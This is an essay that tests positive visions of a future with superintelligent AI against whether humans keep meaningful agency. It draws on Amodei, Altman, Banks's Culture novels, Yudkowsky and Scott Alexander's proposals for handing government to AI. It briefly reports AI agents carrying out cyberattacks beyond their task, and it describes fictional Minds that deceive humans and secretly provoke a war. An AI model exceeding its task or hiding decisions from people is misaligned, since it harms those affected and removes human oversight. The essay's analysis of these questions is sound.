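# Can a Detailed Vision of a Good Future with AI Better Than Humans at Every Cognitive Task Survive Scrutiny?

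## The question and the tests a vision has to pass

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all of them. Most writing about either concerns what could go wrong. A smaller literature describes what success would look like, in essays by company founders, novels, works of philosophy and, since July 2026, a year-by-year scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. These writers disagree about a great deal, but most promise that people will live well alongside machines that outthink them and will still have some say in what happens. Critics doubt that anyone's description of such a world survives close questioning.

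David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, is one of the doubters. He co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that people could lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing their labour and consent, even if engineers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims fit what the people it serves want. On 14 July 2025, Duvenaud and colleagues held a workshop for researchers and policy experts on what comes after AGI. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he says that no one had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected". The best plan on offer was, roughly, to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. That plan would hand much of the deciding to AI, and people who live off property would depend on courts and governments that may no longer need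 anything from them.

Two more workshops followed. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* announced the one held in San Diego in December 2025. A write-up the week after said that nobody had good answers to how the world could be nice for humans, but that people were beginning to agree on useful ways to approach the question. One participant had heard little specific discussion of post-AGI economics and politics, and thought this was mostly because it was nobody's job. Later that month, in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, Duvenaud was still explaining how property rights could erode.

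*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the invitation to the third meeting, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026, asks whether any equilibria preserve "non-competitive human values". The first invitation, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, had asked a similar question a year earlier, namely which good equilibria are stable, "if any". A month after the Berkeley meeting, the invitation was still the newest item on Duvenaud's list of forum posts, which included no summary of the meeting's results. So December brought some progress on how to think about the problem, but the challenge of July 2025 remains open.

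### The premise, and how near it is

Cognitive dominance is the premise that AI does every cognitive task, including planning, judgement and persuasion, better and more cheaply than any human. This is much stronger than AGI. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. That definition leaves out most whole jobs and dealing with other people, whereas cognitive dominance includes negotiating, managing and consoling.

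The words "more cheaply" also matter, because if an AI diagnosed better than doctors but cost ten times as much, a hospital would keep its doctors for ordinary cases. If the AI is also cheaper, the hospital needs another reason to keep them, such as patients who want a human. Because the premise covers judgement, it includes the jobs that people usually expect to keep, such as supervising the machines and setting their goals. The AI may be entirely obedient, since nothing in the premise implies a revolt.

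In December 2026 the premise is still false, and forecasters disagree about how long it will stay false. METR, a research group in Berkeley, tracks the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In its original dataset, that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, January 2026). On 20 November METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Those tasks have checkable answers, however, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that much human work is neither self-contained nor easy to check. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test on messier work at Epoch AI, another research group. Models were given tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects,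 and were held to the standard expected of humans. In November Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met Epoch's employee standard. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that task lengths in real-world work are well below those in the charts, and that the gap is growing. At the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, nonetheless expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would sooner fire all its human researchers than give up its AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a level of ability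 close to cognitive dominance.

### What it means to have a say

People have meaningful agency when their individual and collective choices change outcomes they care about, and when different choices would have led to different outcomes. The second condition is harder to meet. If a town votes for a park and gets one, the vote mattered only if the town would have gotten a swimming pool had most people voted for that instead.

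Descriptions of good futures often offer something that resembles agency instead of agency itself. The most common substitute is comfort. A resident of an excellent nursing home may eat and sleep well but have no influence over the menu, the staff or when the lights go out. People can also have agency without comfort, as a subsistence farmer does when deciding when to sow. Formal authority can exist without agency too. A British bill needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. A pedestrian can even get the feeling of control from a disconnected crossing button, provided the lights change soon afterwards.

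People can also have individual agency without collective agency. Someone might be free to choose a home, friends and projects in a society where no human influences the laws, budget or defence. The visions differ on whether that person has enough of a say, and the definition does not settle it.

### Destinations and processes

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, distinguishes destination visions, which describe an end state to be reached, from process visions, which describe rules or conditions meant to produce good outcomes and leave the end state open. The survey calls process visions "generators". A destination vision succeeds only if the world reaches the state described, while a process vision succeeds if people can still correct course, however unfamiliar the world has become. They therefore differ on lock-in,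 a choice of values, rulers or institutions that nobody can later reverse. Someone with a destination in mind may accept lock-in to secure it, but a defender of a process sees lock-in as the failure to avoid.

The survey groups positive visions into five overlapping clusters. In the first, abundance and easy negotiation make cooperation more beneficial than conflict. In the second, liberal pluralism, communities pursue their own ideas of the good and members have a right to leave. The third consists of waypoint futures, such as William MacAskill's viatopia, which postpone permanent choices. In the fourth, cosmic bargains, humanity accepts a bounded share of the universe beside its AI successors. In the fifth, preference extrapolation, AI works out what people would want on reflection and acts on it. The author treats these as ingredients to combine and leaves out visions in which humanity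 simply hands the future to AI, because whether those are positive at all is among the most contested questions in the field.

On this account, much of the disagreement between clusters is about prior questions, so two readers can agree on every detail of a vision and still differ about whether to want it. People who fear catastrophic misuse tolerate more concentrated power than people who fear a permanent ruler. Those who expect attack to be easier than defence may reluctantly prefer a single dominant authority. Those who think a capable enough reasoner could discover moral truth have less reason to insist that many communities experiment side by side.

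### Six tests

Nearly all the surveyed visions assume cured diseases, clean energy and material plenty. Even if we grant all of that, six questions remain, and they apply whether a vision describes a destination or a process.

*Role* comes first because it applies the definition of agency directly. The question is what humans decide, and a full answer names a decision, the people who make it, and what would change if they chose differently. *Mapping Positive Visions* found most visions ambiguous about whether humans remain central agents, become protected beneficiaries of smarter systems, or give way altogether. Listing offices reserved for humans does not settle the question, because an AI that persuades better than anyone can shape a choice before a human makes it. If everyone has a personal AI agent, it is hard to distinguish representing a person's preferences from shaping them. A writer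 may legitimately reply that agency matters less than welfare, but that reply needs an argument.

The *livelihood* test is whether a vision explains what secures people's claim on resources. For most adults today, wages do, and the ability to earn them is also a safeguard. Duvenaud pointed out in a forum exchange that someone who loses their savings but can still work does not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses the pension might. Under cognitive dominance, many more people are in the pensioner's position, living on shares, state payments or gifts. At the December workshop, Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust was credited with the point that a proper global basic income is enormously expensive. One reply was that even 1% of the AI companies would be enough to support everyone, given the wealth to come. Both claims can be true, because a sum that is huge by present standards can be small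 in a much larger economy. To pass the test, a vision must explain who pays and why they go on paying people whose work they do not need. Political pressure may keep the payments coming, but in an unpleasant way. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Duvenaud imagined citizens becoming full-time activists because lobbying for a larger payment would be the only way left to get ahead.

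Suppose two companies own equally capable AI. One holds every large decision until a human board has understood and approved it, and the other lets the AI act at once. If the board's judgement adds nothing, as the premise implies, the first company's decisions are slower but no better. It grows more slowly and in time owns a smaller share of the economy. The same reasoning applies to armies and states. *Stability* is the problem of how to keep those who cede more to AI from outcompeting the rest. Possible answers include an enforceable agreement, technology that makes defending cheaper than attacking, a single authority with no rivals, or evidence that the advantage is too small to matter. The size of that advantage is disputed, and speakers at the July 2025 workshop took opposing sides on whether competition erodes citizens' welfare.

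*Purpose* is a separate matter from income, because even a person with a guaranteed fortune has to find something worth doing when a machine could do any of it better. Some activities, such as playing with one's children or swimming in the sea, seem to stay worthwhile easily because it doesn't matter if someone else could do them better. Others, like medical research, get much of their worth from the result, which under the premise would arrive sooner without human help. Competition for status would certainly continue, since abundance cannot give everyone first place. The test is whether a vision identifies what is worth doing and for whom, since an answer that works for athletes may not work for surgeons.

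For *disagreement*, the question is whose values prevail. *Mapping Positive Visions* gives the example of two groups that claim the same holy site, where no amount of wealth can produce a second one. The standard proposal is a lottery, but somebody has to run it and make the loser accept the result. Larger versions of the problem concern who gets counted (only living humans, or also animals and digital minds) and who enforces the terms on which people differ. A right to leave one's community, for instance, needs an enforcer strong enough to override any community, and nobody can leave the enforcer's reach. The survey suggests a partial solution, which is to make the basic framework like a constitution, hard to amend but not impossible. That solution depends heavily on the difference between "hard to amend" and "locked in".

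The last test, *transition*, is whether a vision explains how people could get there from here. The survey's main criticism is that positive visions tend to describe a settled world and skip the period before it, when AI is advancing, the institutions for cooperation are half built, and it is unsettled who will hold power. Abundance might remove the motive for conflict once it arrives, but the prospect of it could set off a final struggle for advantage beforehand.

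How long that period might last is now a practical question. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how good the estimate is. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Given that uncertainty, he considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback in case the decisive events come later.

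## Machines of Loving Grace and other company accounts of abundance

The people who run AI companies have described what success would look like. The most detailed account is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The essay covers physical health, mental health, poverty, government and work over the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Powerful AI is close to cognitive dominance, except that it need not be cheaper than people at everything, and Amodei's optimism about jobs depends on that exception.

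### The compressed century

Amodei asks how much greater intelligence would help with a given problem and what else limits progress. Cells take time to grow, some data do not exist yet, chaotic systems are hard to predict, and people have laws and habits that a well-behaved AI would respect. Biology faces many of these limits, but he still thinks AI would speed it up enormously. He estimates that major discoveries like the gene-editing method CRISPR, made about once a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

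So Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50–100 years of biological progress into 5–10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical of fitting a hundred years of progress into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

His forecasts for the period include prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness, and a doubling of the human lifespan to 150. He also says cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more. He admits that he has no rigorous method for these forecasts, and some of the numbers have weaker support than they appear to. Cancer death rates, he says, have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take almost 150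 years, so his figure needs more than the century of progress he compresses. The lifespan forecast extends a twentieth-century rise from about 40 to 75 years. He acknowledges that this rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and not from slowing ageing. Still, each forecast has a target, a rough date and a reason, so readers can challenge it.

The essay gets vaguer as it moves away from medicine. Amodei hopes that perhaps half of the health benefits will reach even the poorest countries within the same 5–10 years, and calls 20% annual economic growth in the developing world a "dream scenario". He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI and then offer to share the benefits with countries that support the coalition.

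Amodei's answer to the *role* test, what humans would decide, is uncertain. He does not want AI to replace judges, and he doubts that governments should hand economic policy to an AI planner. But half of his 20% growth would come from better economic decisions, and he imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" making them. He says that poor countries should be free to refuse such advisers. If they accept, and the growth depends on following the advice, it is hard to see what a human finance minister would still decide.

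### The long run

Amodei finds work and meaning harder than his other subjects and says he keeps the section short because he lacks clear answers. He thinks people can find meaning in things that AI does better, since most of us are not the best in the world at anything. He worries more about income. As long as AI can do only 90% of a job, he expects people to do much more of the remaining 10% and earn more for it. In the long run, however, he thinks AI will become "so broadly effective and so cheap" that this will stop happening, and "our current economic setup will no longer make sense".

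"Machines of Loving Grace" spends one paragraph on what might replace the current economy. One possibility is a large universal basic income, though Amodei suspects that would be only a small part of the answer. AI systems might run a capitalist economy and hand out resources to people. The economy could run on "Whuffie points", a reputation-based currency Cory Doctorow invented for a novel. Or people might stay economically valuable in some way that economists have not foreseen. Amodei says that all of these have many possible problems, and that nobody has yet envisioned the answer well.

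Amodei says who would decide how much people get in only one of his ideas, the AI-run economy. The AI systems would reward whatever they thought it made sense to reward in humans, using a judgement "ultimately derived from human values". This is closer to a child's allowance than to a wage, because a person could get more by behaving in ways the systems approved of, and Amodei describes no way for people to change what the systems approve of.

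His next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), is about risks, and in it he expects the long run to arrive much sooner. He repeats a forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Displaced farmers once moved into factories, but he expects AI to be good at the new jobs as well as the old ones. If users find a gap in its abilities, companies train the next model to fill it. His remedies include better data on job losses, philanthropy, progressive taxes, and companies continuing to pay staff who no longer produce economic value. Amodei says these only provide more time. He writes, "In the end AI will be able to do everything", and hopes that by then AI can help restructure markets so that they work for everyone. This is largely the same plan, asking AI what to do, that Duvenaud found to be the best on offer.

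In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warned of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". He suggested paying for a basic income with taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, or giving everyone a capital account. He also wrote that people's need for meaning, purpose and agency is "ultimately more important" than their need for income, but that policy cannot directly address it, so he left it to society as a whole.

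Amodei has clearly reversed his position only on speed. In January he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and allowed only for a slight slowdown, which democracies could manage if they denied chips to their rivals. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons, which are that AI has begun to help build its own successors and that AI agents in an experiment had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, then companies in democracies would agree on limits, and then governments would do the same. The plan begins to answer the *transition* test, which the 2024 essay mostly skipped, but it is a plan for safety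 and does not settle who gets paid. He still repeated in September that AI could cure most major diseases in 5–10 years, and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) stood by the benefits for medicine and poverty.

### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

Some economists argue that people will keep paid work even if AI is better at everything. Their argument comes from trade theory, in which who makes what depends on how much of one thing each producer gives up to make another.

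Suppose an AI can either write a report or translate ten letters in one minute, while a human needs a whole day to write the same report or translate two letters. The AI is far better at both tasks, but it gives up ten translated letters to write a report, while the human gives up only two. If the human writes the report, the AI can use the minute it saves to translate ten letters. If they swap jobs, they produce the same report but only two letters. Hiring the human therefore brings a gain, so the human should find work.

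The trouble is that the human's wage would be very low. The human's day of work saves only one minute of the AI's time, which costs about 1.7 cents. Nobody needs to pay more than that for the report, however valuable it is, because the AI will write it for that price. Over an eight-hour day, that comes to about a fifth of a cent an hour.

Prices would fall too, and 1.7 cents would buy ten translated letters. But people also need food and housing, which take land and energy that the owners of AI also want, so rent may not fall along with the price of translation. Even the tiny wage assumes that hiring someone takes no time or money. Amodei points out that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, very small transaction costs could make the trade not worthwhile. If the AI needed two minutes to explain the task and check the result, it would lose time by accepting the human's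 help, even for free.

The ceiling on what the human can charge depends on the price of AI's time. If chips or electricity were so scarce that an hour of the AI cost $6,000, the minute it needs for the report would cost $100, and the human could charge almost that much. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which growth does not depend on. In his model, AI takes over all the bottleneck work as computing power expands, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Their wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace them, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. Wages themselves need not go to zero, because a steady wage becomes a smaller share of income as the economy grows. But wages stay high only if computing power stays expensive, and companies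 that sell AI have a strong incentive to build more of it.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a similar pair of outcomes in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that machines cannot yet do, but they collapse if there is a limit to how hard human tasks get and AI reaches it. Cognitive dominance puts us in the second case, at least for mental work. People might keep physical work for longer. Amodei expected this in 2024, but by 2026 he thought the extra time would be short, because AI would speed up the development of robots and then control them.

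Korinek also worked on a set of scenarios for Anthropic that stop well short of that limit. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, picks out the most extreme one, in which America's GDP in 2030 is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI. Labour's share falls from 60% to 45.2%, but workers' total income hardly changes because GDP is so much larger. Tabarrok takes this as support for his view that a falling share need not mean falling pay. He is right about total income, but many workers still lose. According to Huxiu's *当AI让GDP暴涨32%，劳动者却可能更穷* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed in the same scenario, and wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower. Income from capital rises by 81.4%.

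The ceiling does not apply to work that customers specifically want a human to do. If a family wants a human priest at a funeral, AI cannot supply one, however well it consoles people. This is the best reason to expect some paid work to survive even if AI is better than humans at every cognitive task. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, relies on a similar idea in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he writes that people are hard-wired to care about other people and do not care much about machines.

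It is unclear how much work there would be. Amodei describes how his sister, during a difficult pregnancy, found Claude better than the people caring for her at both bedside manner and diagnosis. People may want a human less often than they expect. The customers also need money. A village of priests, musicians and carers can pay one another, but to buy food and electricity from an economy run by AI, they must sell something to whoever owns it.

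### Living on ownership or a dividend

If people can no longer live on wages, they need to own something or receive a payment from those who do. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed that the United States tax large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and privately held land at 2.5% of its value, payable in cash. A national fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. American companies were then worth about $50 trillion and the land about $30 trillion. Altman assumed that both would double within a decade and that the tax itself would lower their value by 15%. That leaves $136 trillion, and 2.5% of it, split among 250 million adults, comes to roughly $13,500 each a year. This is only slightly above the official 2021 poverty line of $12,880 for a person living alone, though Altman expected AI to make most things much cheaper.

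*The Gentle Singularity*, published four years later, includes no such calculation. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, and says the world will get richer so quickly that people will be able to seriously consider policies they never could before.

By mid-2026 the companies were discussing such policies with politicians. WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026) describes a week in June when OpenAI adopted "widely shared" gains as one of its goals and President Trump said he would talk to AI companies about "giving back" to the public. Altman had recently met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss giving the public a stake in AI companies through a wealth fund. Anthropic published recommendations for three levels of disruption, with unemployment at 5%, 10%, and an "unprecedented" level. For the last level, it listed basic income, sovereign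 wealth funds and shared equity, and called the situation "novel economic territory". Unemployment was 4.3%, and as Semafor's *Anthropic's Amodei calls for workers' rights over AI* noted, it was not clear that AI had eliminated any jobs yet.

A large enough dividend would give people enough money to live on, to spend as they liked. It would not give them much say over the companies that pay for it, unless the shares carried votes and people voted together. Altman's fund would also pay only American adults, so a call-centre worker in Manila who lost a job to an American model would get nothing from it.

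To pass the *livelihood* test, an account must explain who pays and why they go on paying. Altman explains well who pays. Alaska is a useful precedent for whether the payments would last, since it has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend because the state was short of revenue, and the following year Alaska's supreme court ruled that he had the power to do so. Residents could at least respond, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to pay the dividend in full.

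Voters might have less leverage in a fully automated economy. Amodei writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if that leverage goes away. Writers on gradual disempowerment and the "intelligence curse" build a whole argument on this. He nonetheless tells billionaires to support a well-designed tax, because otherwise they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". But rich people have reason to fear a mob only while soldiers and police might side with it, and elsewhere in the same essay he worries about drone armies that a handful of people could operate without anyone else's cooperation. The threat works best early on, which is a reason to set up a dividend while workers are still needed.

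Private property looks safer than a dividend, since no legislature has to approve it each year. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that we do not rob retired people, even though they no longer work and could not put up much of a fight, because doing so would threaten the laws that keep the peace among the rest of us. He argued that capable machines would also need laws to deal with one another, and that if humans shared those laws, human property would be safe for the same reason. Leaving that property alone would also cost the machines little, since it would be a small part of a huge economy.

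I think the weak point here is the assumption that one law has to cover everybody. In the nineteenth century, American courts protected settlers' property from other settlers while the federal government took land from Native Americans, and this did not make the settlers' titles less secure. Secure property rights also do nothing for a person who has no savings when wages collapse. Amodei's suggestion of capital accounts for everyone is more promising than either a yearly payment or existing property alone, because it would give people an asset before they need it.

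### Which futures the essays leave out

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) objects to the whole genre. The paper compares *Machines of Loving Grace* with *The Intelligence Age*, Altman's much shorter essay from September 2024, and finds the same four moves in both. Each author says he is not a prophet but predicts the future anyway, presents AGI as the next step in history, concedes some risks without becoming less optimistic, and makes companies like his own seem indispensable. Barkett argues that, as a result, some futures never get discussed, such as those where AI develops at a different pace or under different institutions. The essays present poor and sick people as beneficiaries but give them no part in deciding what the future should be.

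Amodei does treat the basic development of AI as inevitable unless the risks derail it, and he writes that rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values are where humanity "was already headed". But the criticism about pace is now out of date, because Amodei himself argues for slower progress and, according to The Indian Express, Altman agrees with him. Barkett could fairly reply that a slower future became respectable only once two chief executives had endorsed it. The paper's evidence is also limited to a close reading of two texts, which, as Barkett makes clear, cannot show whether readers were persuaded.

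A related complaint is that such promises can't be checked. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation that attract money and belief but lie so far in an undefined future that they are nearly impossible to verify now. This seems unfair to the medical forecasts, because everyone will know if most major diseases are still killing people in 2036. The criticism fits the passage on work much better, since no observation could count against what Amodei suspects there, that "some new and stranger thing will be needed".

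The simplest defence of these essays is that curing disease is worth wanting whatever happens to the economy. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone in that position can accept the cure without first working out what will happen to wages, and preventing Alzheimer's would preserve people's ability to make choices. I find this convincing, but it defends only the medical chapters, and people could have better medicine in many different societies, including ones where they decide nothing else. For a picture of the society itself, Amodei turns to fiction. Near the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, he writes that its principles resemble those of the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels.

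## The Culture and the proposal to hand government to a benevolent AI

Iain M. Banks, a Scottish writer, published nine novels and a book of stories about the Culture between 1987 and 2012. Trillions of people live in the Culture, mostly aboard huge ships or on ring-shaped artificial worlds called orbitals. They live for 350 to 400 years, use no money, and work only if they enjoy it. The Minds, AIs vastly more intelligent than any human, run the ships and orbitals and are fond of their inhabitants. Machines have outthought people for thousands of years, and most people seem happy about it.

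Like Amodei, Elon Musk leads an AI company and has brought up the Culture. He calls the novels the best picture of an AI future, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* Part of the appeal must be that Banks describes a whole working society with superintelligence in it, which the company essays don't. In *The Player of Games* (1988), Gurgeh, a brilliant game player from the Culture, travels to a cruel empire that chooses its ruler by a vast board game. He beats the emperor by playing as someone from the Culture would. Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values can win even in a contest designed by ruthless people.

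The same plot is awkward for anyone who cares about human agency, because Gurgeh's moves change history in a direction the Minds chose. A drone blackmails him into making the trip, and the Minds who send him do not tell him beforehand that they want his victory to bring the empire down. On the last page, readers learn that the drone who accompanied him was the blackmailer in disguise.

### Who decides in the Culture

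Banks described the Culture's politics in "A Few Notes on the Culture", an essay that his friend Ken MacLeod posted to an internet newsgroup in August 1994. Anyone may propose a vote on any subject at any time. Every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. If a matter concerns only part of a habitat, the people and machines it affects vote on it. A Mind or another supervising machine then usually carries out the result. Humans take turns as liaison officers but have hardly any executive power.

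The Culture has no laws in the usual sense. People stop inviting a rude neighbour to parties, and a murderer gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. People can also leave. Banks argues that this freedom is hard to take away in space, because ships and habitats have to be nearly self-sufficient, and a government has little power over people who can supply themselves and move away. When the Culture goes to war with the Idirans, a religious empire, a pacifist faction breaks away and takes no part.

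People in the Culture have some meaningful agency. If the residents of an orbital vote for a forest instead of a lake, they get a forest. They have less say when the stakes are higher. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds secretly provokes a brutal species called the Affront into declaring war, so that the Culture will have an excuse to defeat and reform it. Humans could outvote the Minds many times over, but they don't vote on this because nobody tells them about it. Other Minds uncover the plot and deal with it.

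Very little restrains the Minds except other Minds. They consider it disgusting to read a person's thoughts without permission, and in *Excession* they shun a ship that does this and give it an obscene nickname, but they do not stop it. Banks explains their good nature by saying that earlier AIs designed them to enjoy existence and want to understand it. That explanation is enough for a novel, but anyone who wants to build the Culture would have to know how the first AIs turned out kind, which is most of what the *transition* test requires.

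Banks did worry about what the humans would do. He wrote that people hate to feel useless, and that the amount of supervision a machine needs could be adjusted to match the number of people who want to supervise. This is uncomfortably close to the disconnected crossing button, because if a factory runs equally well with ten supervisors or none, supervising it is a hobby rather than necessary work.

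### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is now best known for arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In his December 2008 blog post "Amputation of Destiny", he criticised the Culture and described what would be wrong with a future in which the AI behaves well.

Yudkowsky compares the Culture with C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children arrive there to fulfil a prophecy, but the lion Aslan does nearly everything that matters, and the children become hangers-on in what should have been their own story. Humans have the same problem in the Culture, because the Minds are better at everything important.

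He then argues that this would be a loss in real life as well as a flaw in a book. People want their own efforts to settle things that matter. If we created beings who outclassed us from the start, we would lose that, however kind they were and however well we lived, and he calls this loss an amputation.

In his view, this happens because the Minds are people, with feelings and personalities, who live in the same social world as the humans they outshine. A powerful system with no inner life would be more like a law of nature, and people would not feel upstaged by it. He therefore wanted the first superintelligence not to be a person, and hoped that humans could become more intelligent at their own pace.

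One reply is that the Culture may be a good place to live even if it makes a poor setting for a novel. Readers want danger and hard choices, which is why Banks usually sends his characters outside the Culture to find them. Most people would still rather raise children on an orbital than in the empire that Gurgeh visits. It is also unclear how many people are main characters now. A nurse in Leeds does not help decide Britain's foreign policy, but she does not usually feel that someone has amputated her destiny, because her patients depend on her. This reply only partly succeeds, because under cognitive dominance her patients would also do better without her.

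A more serious difficulty is that Yudkowsky's remedy addresses people's status but not their influence. Suppose an unconscious system sets the national budget and nobody can overrule it. The nurse has no rival to feel inferior to, but she has as little say as she would if a conscious Mind had set it. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), Banks experimented with keeping humans relevant by imagining a few dozen people out of trillions who can guess the right answers to hard problems as reliably as the Minds can. Even if such people existed, their ability would not make anyone else relevant.

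### Five versions of handover

Since October 2026, people in and around the AI companies have been arguing about whether to attempt something like the Culture through handover, which means deliberately giving AI final authority over some or all of government. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the idea in *Against Against Handover*. He distinguishes it from successionism, the view that AIs should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Supporters of handover want humans to put their own interests first, and think well-aligned AIs in charge might serve those interests best.

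Some people welcome the replacement of humanity by AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man" the best account of this impulse. Davis proposes that creating our successors may be humanity's purpose. Musk has described the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for humanity, its "biological bootloader". This position gives up the aim of human agency, so leaving people without a say isn't a failure by its own standards. But most people who want a good future want it to include people.

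Alexander starts from the idea that the state is a service provider, supplying order, coordination and redistribution. He argues that if robots did this better, we should let them, just as we would let them collect the rubbish. He describes five versions, from weakest to strongest.

Alexander calls the weakest one Kemalist AI, a name that recalls the Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. A would-be tyrant today needs workers and soldiers, many of whom believe in democracy, but AI could replace both. A president who commands the robot army can stage a coup at any time. If orders also need approval from the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, they and the president can stage one together. Alexander mentions a system in which 51% of voters approve every military order with private cryptographic keys, but he doubts that anyone would implement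 it. He would rather align the AI soldiers to democracy itself, so that they refuse to overthrow it no matter who gives the order.

The Turkish example also shows what can go wrong. In 1960 the army overthrew an elected government to protect the republic, and the following year the new regime hanged the prime minister, Adnan Menderes. A guardian of democracy has to decide what counts as a threat to it. Human soldiers come from the public and change their views along with it, whereas AI soldiers would keep the idea of democracy their makers gave them unless someone could retrain them. Anyone who could do that could also stage a coup. Alexander admits that his version is more final than relying on human soldiers.

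In President Claude, Alexander imagines that a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for office. He asks whether you would choose a perfectly aligned "Claude 10" over four well-known American politicians. It cannot lie, wants nothing for itself, and agrees with you more than they do. His case is partly that another fifty years of political decline at the recent speed would, he expects, end in dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation. He also points out that psychopaths could use AI-made propaganda to win elections. Voters would keep a real power if they could remove Claude 10 after four years, but it is less clear that they would ever use it against the most persuasive candidate in history, even if they should.

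In Parliament of Angels, each citizen has an AI representative. You teach it your politics by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a commentator you like and the few points where you disagree. It then spends thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's representatives and votes as you would if you were smarter and better informed, though you can override it. Alexander contrasts this with ballot measures in California, where interest groups hide favours to themselves in long proposals that voters have no time to read.

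This version could give ordinary people more influence than they have now. If you held different views, your representative would vote differently, as the definition of meaningful agency requires. The weak point is the phrase "if you were cleverer", because someone has to decide which of your opinions are mistakes. It would help you to have your arithmetic corrected, but a representative that also corrected your religious beliefs would no longer be representing you.

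The fourth version is Night Watchman and the fifth is God. Political philosophers call a state a night watchman if it protects people from violence, theft and fraud but otherwise leaves them alone.

### The argument for letting AI arrange the world

In a passage that Teslo quotes, Alexander says that if we built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and for humanity. We could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

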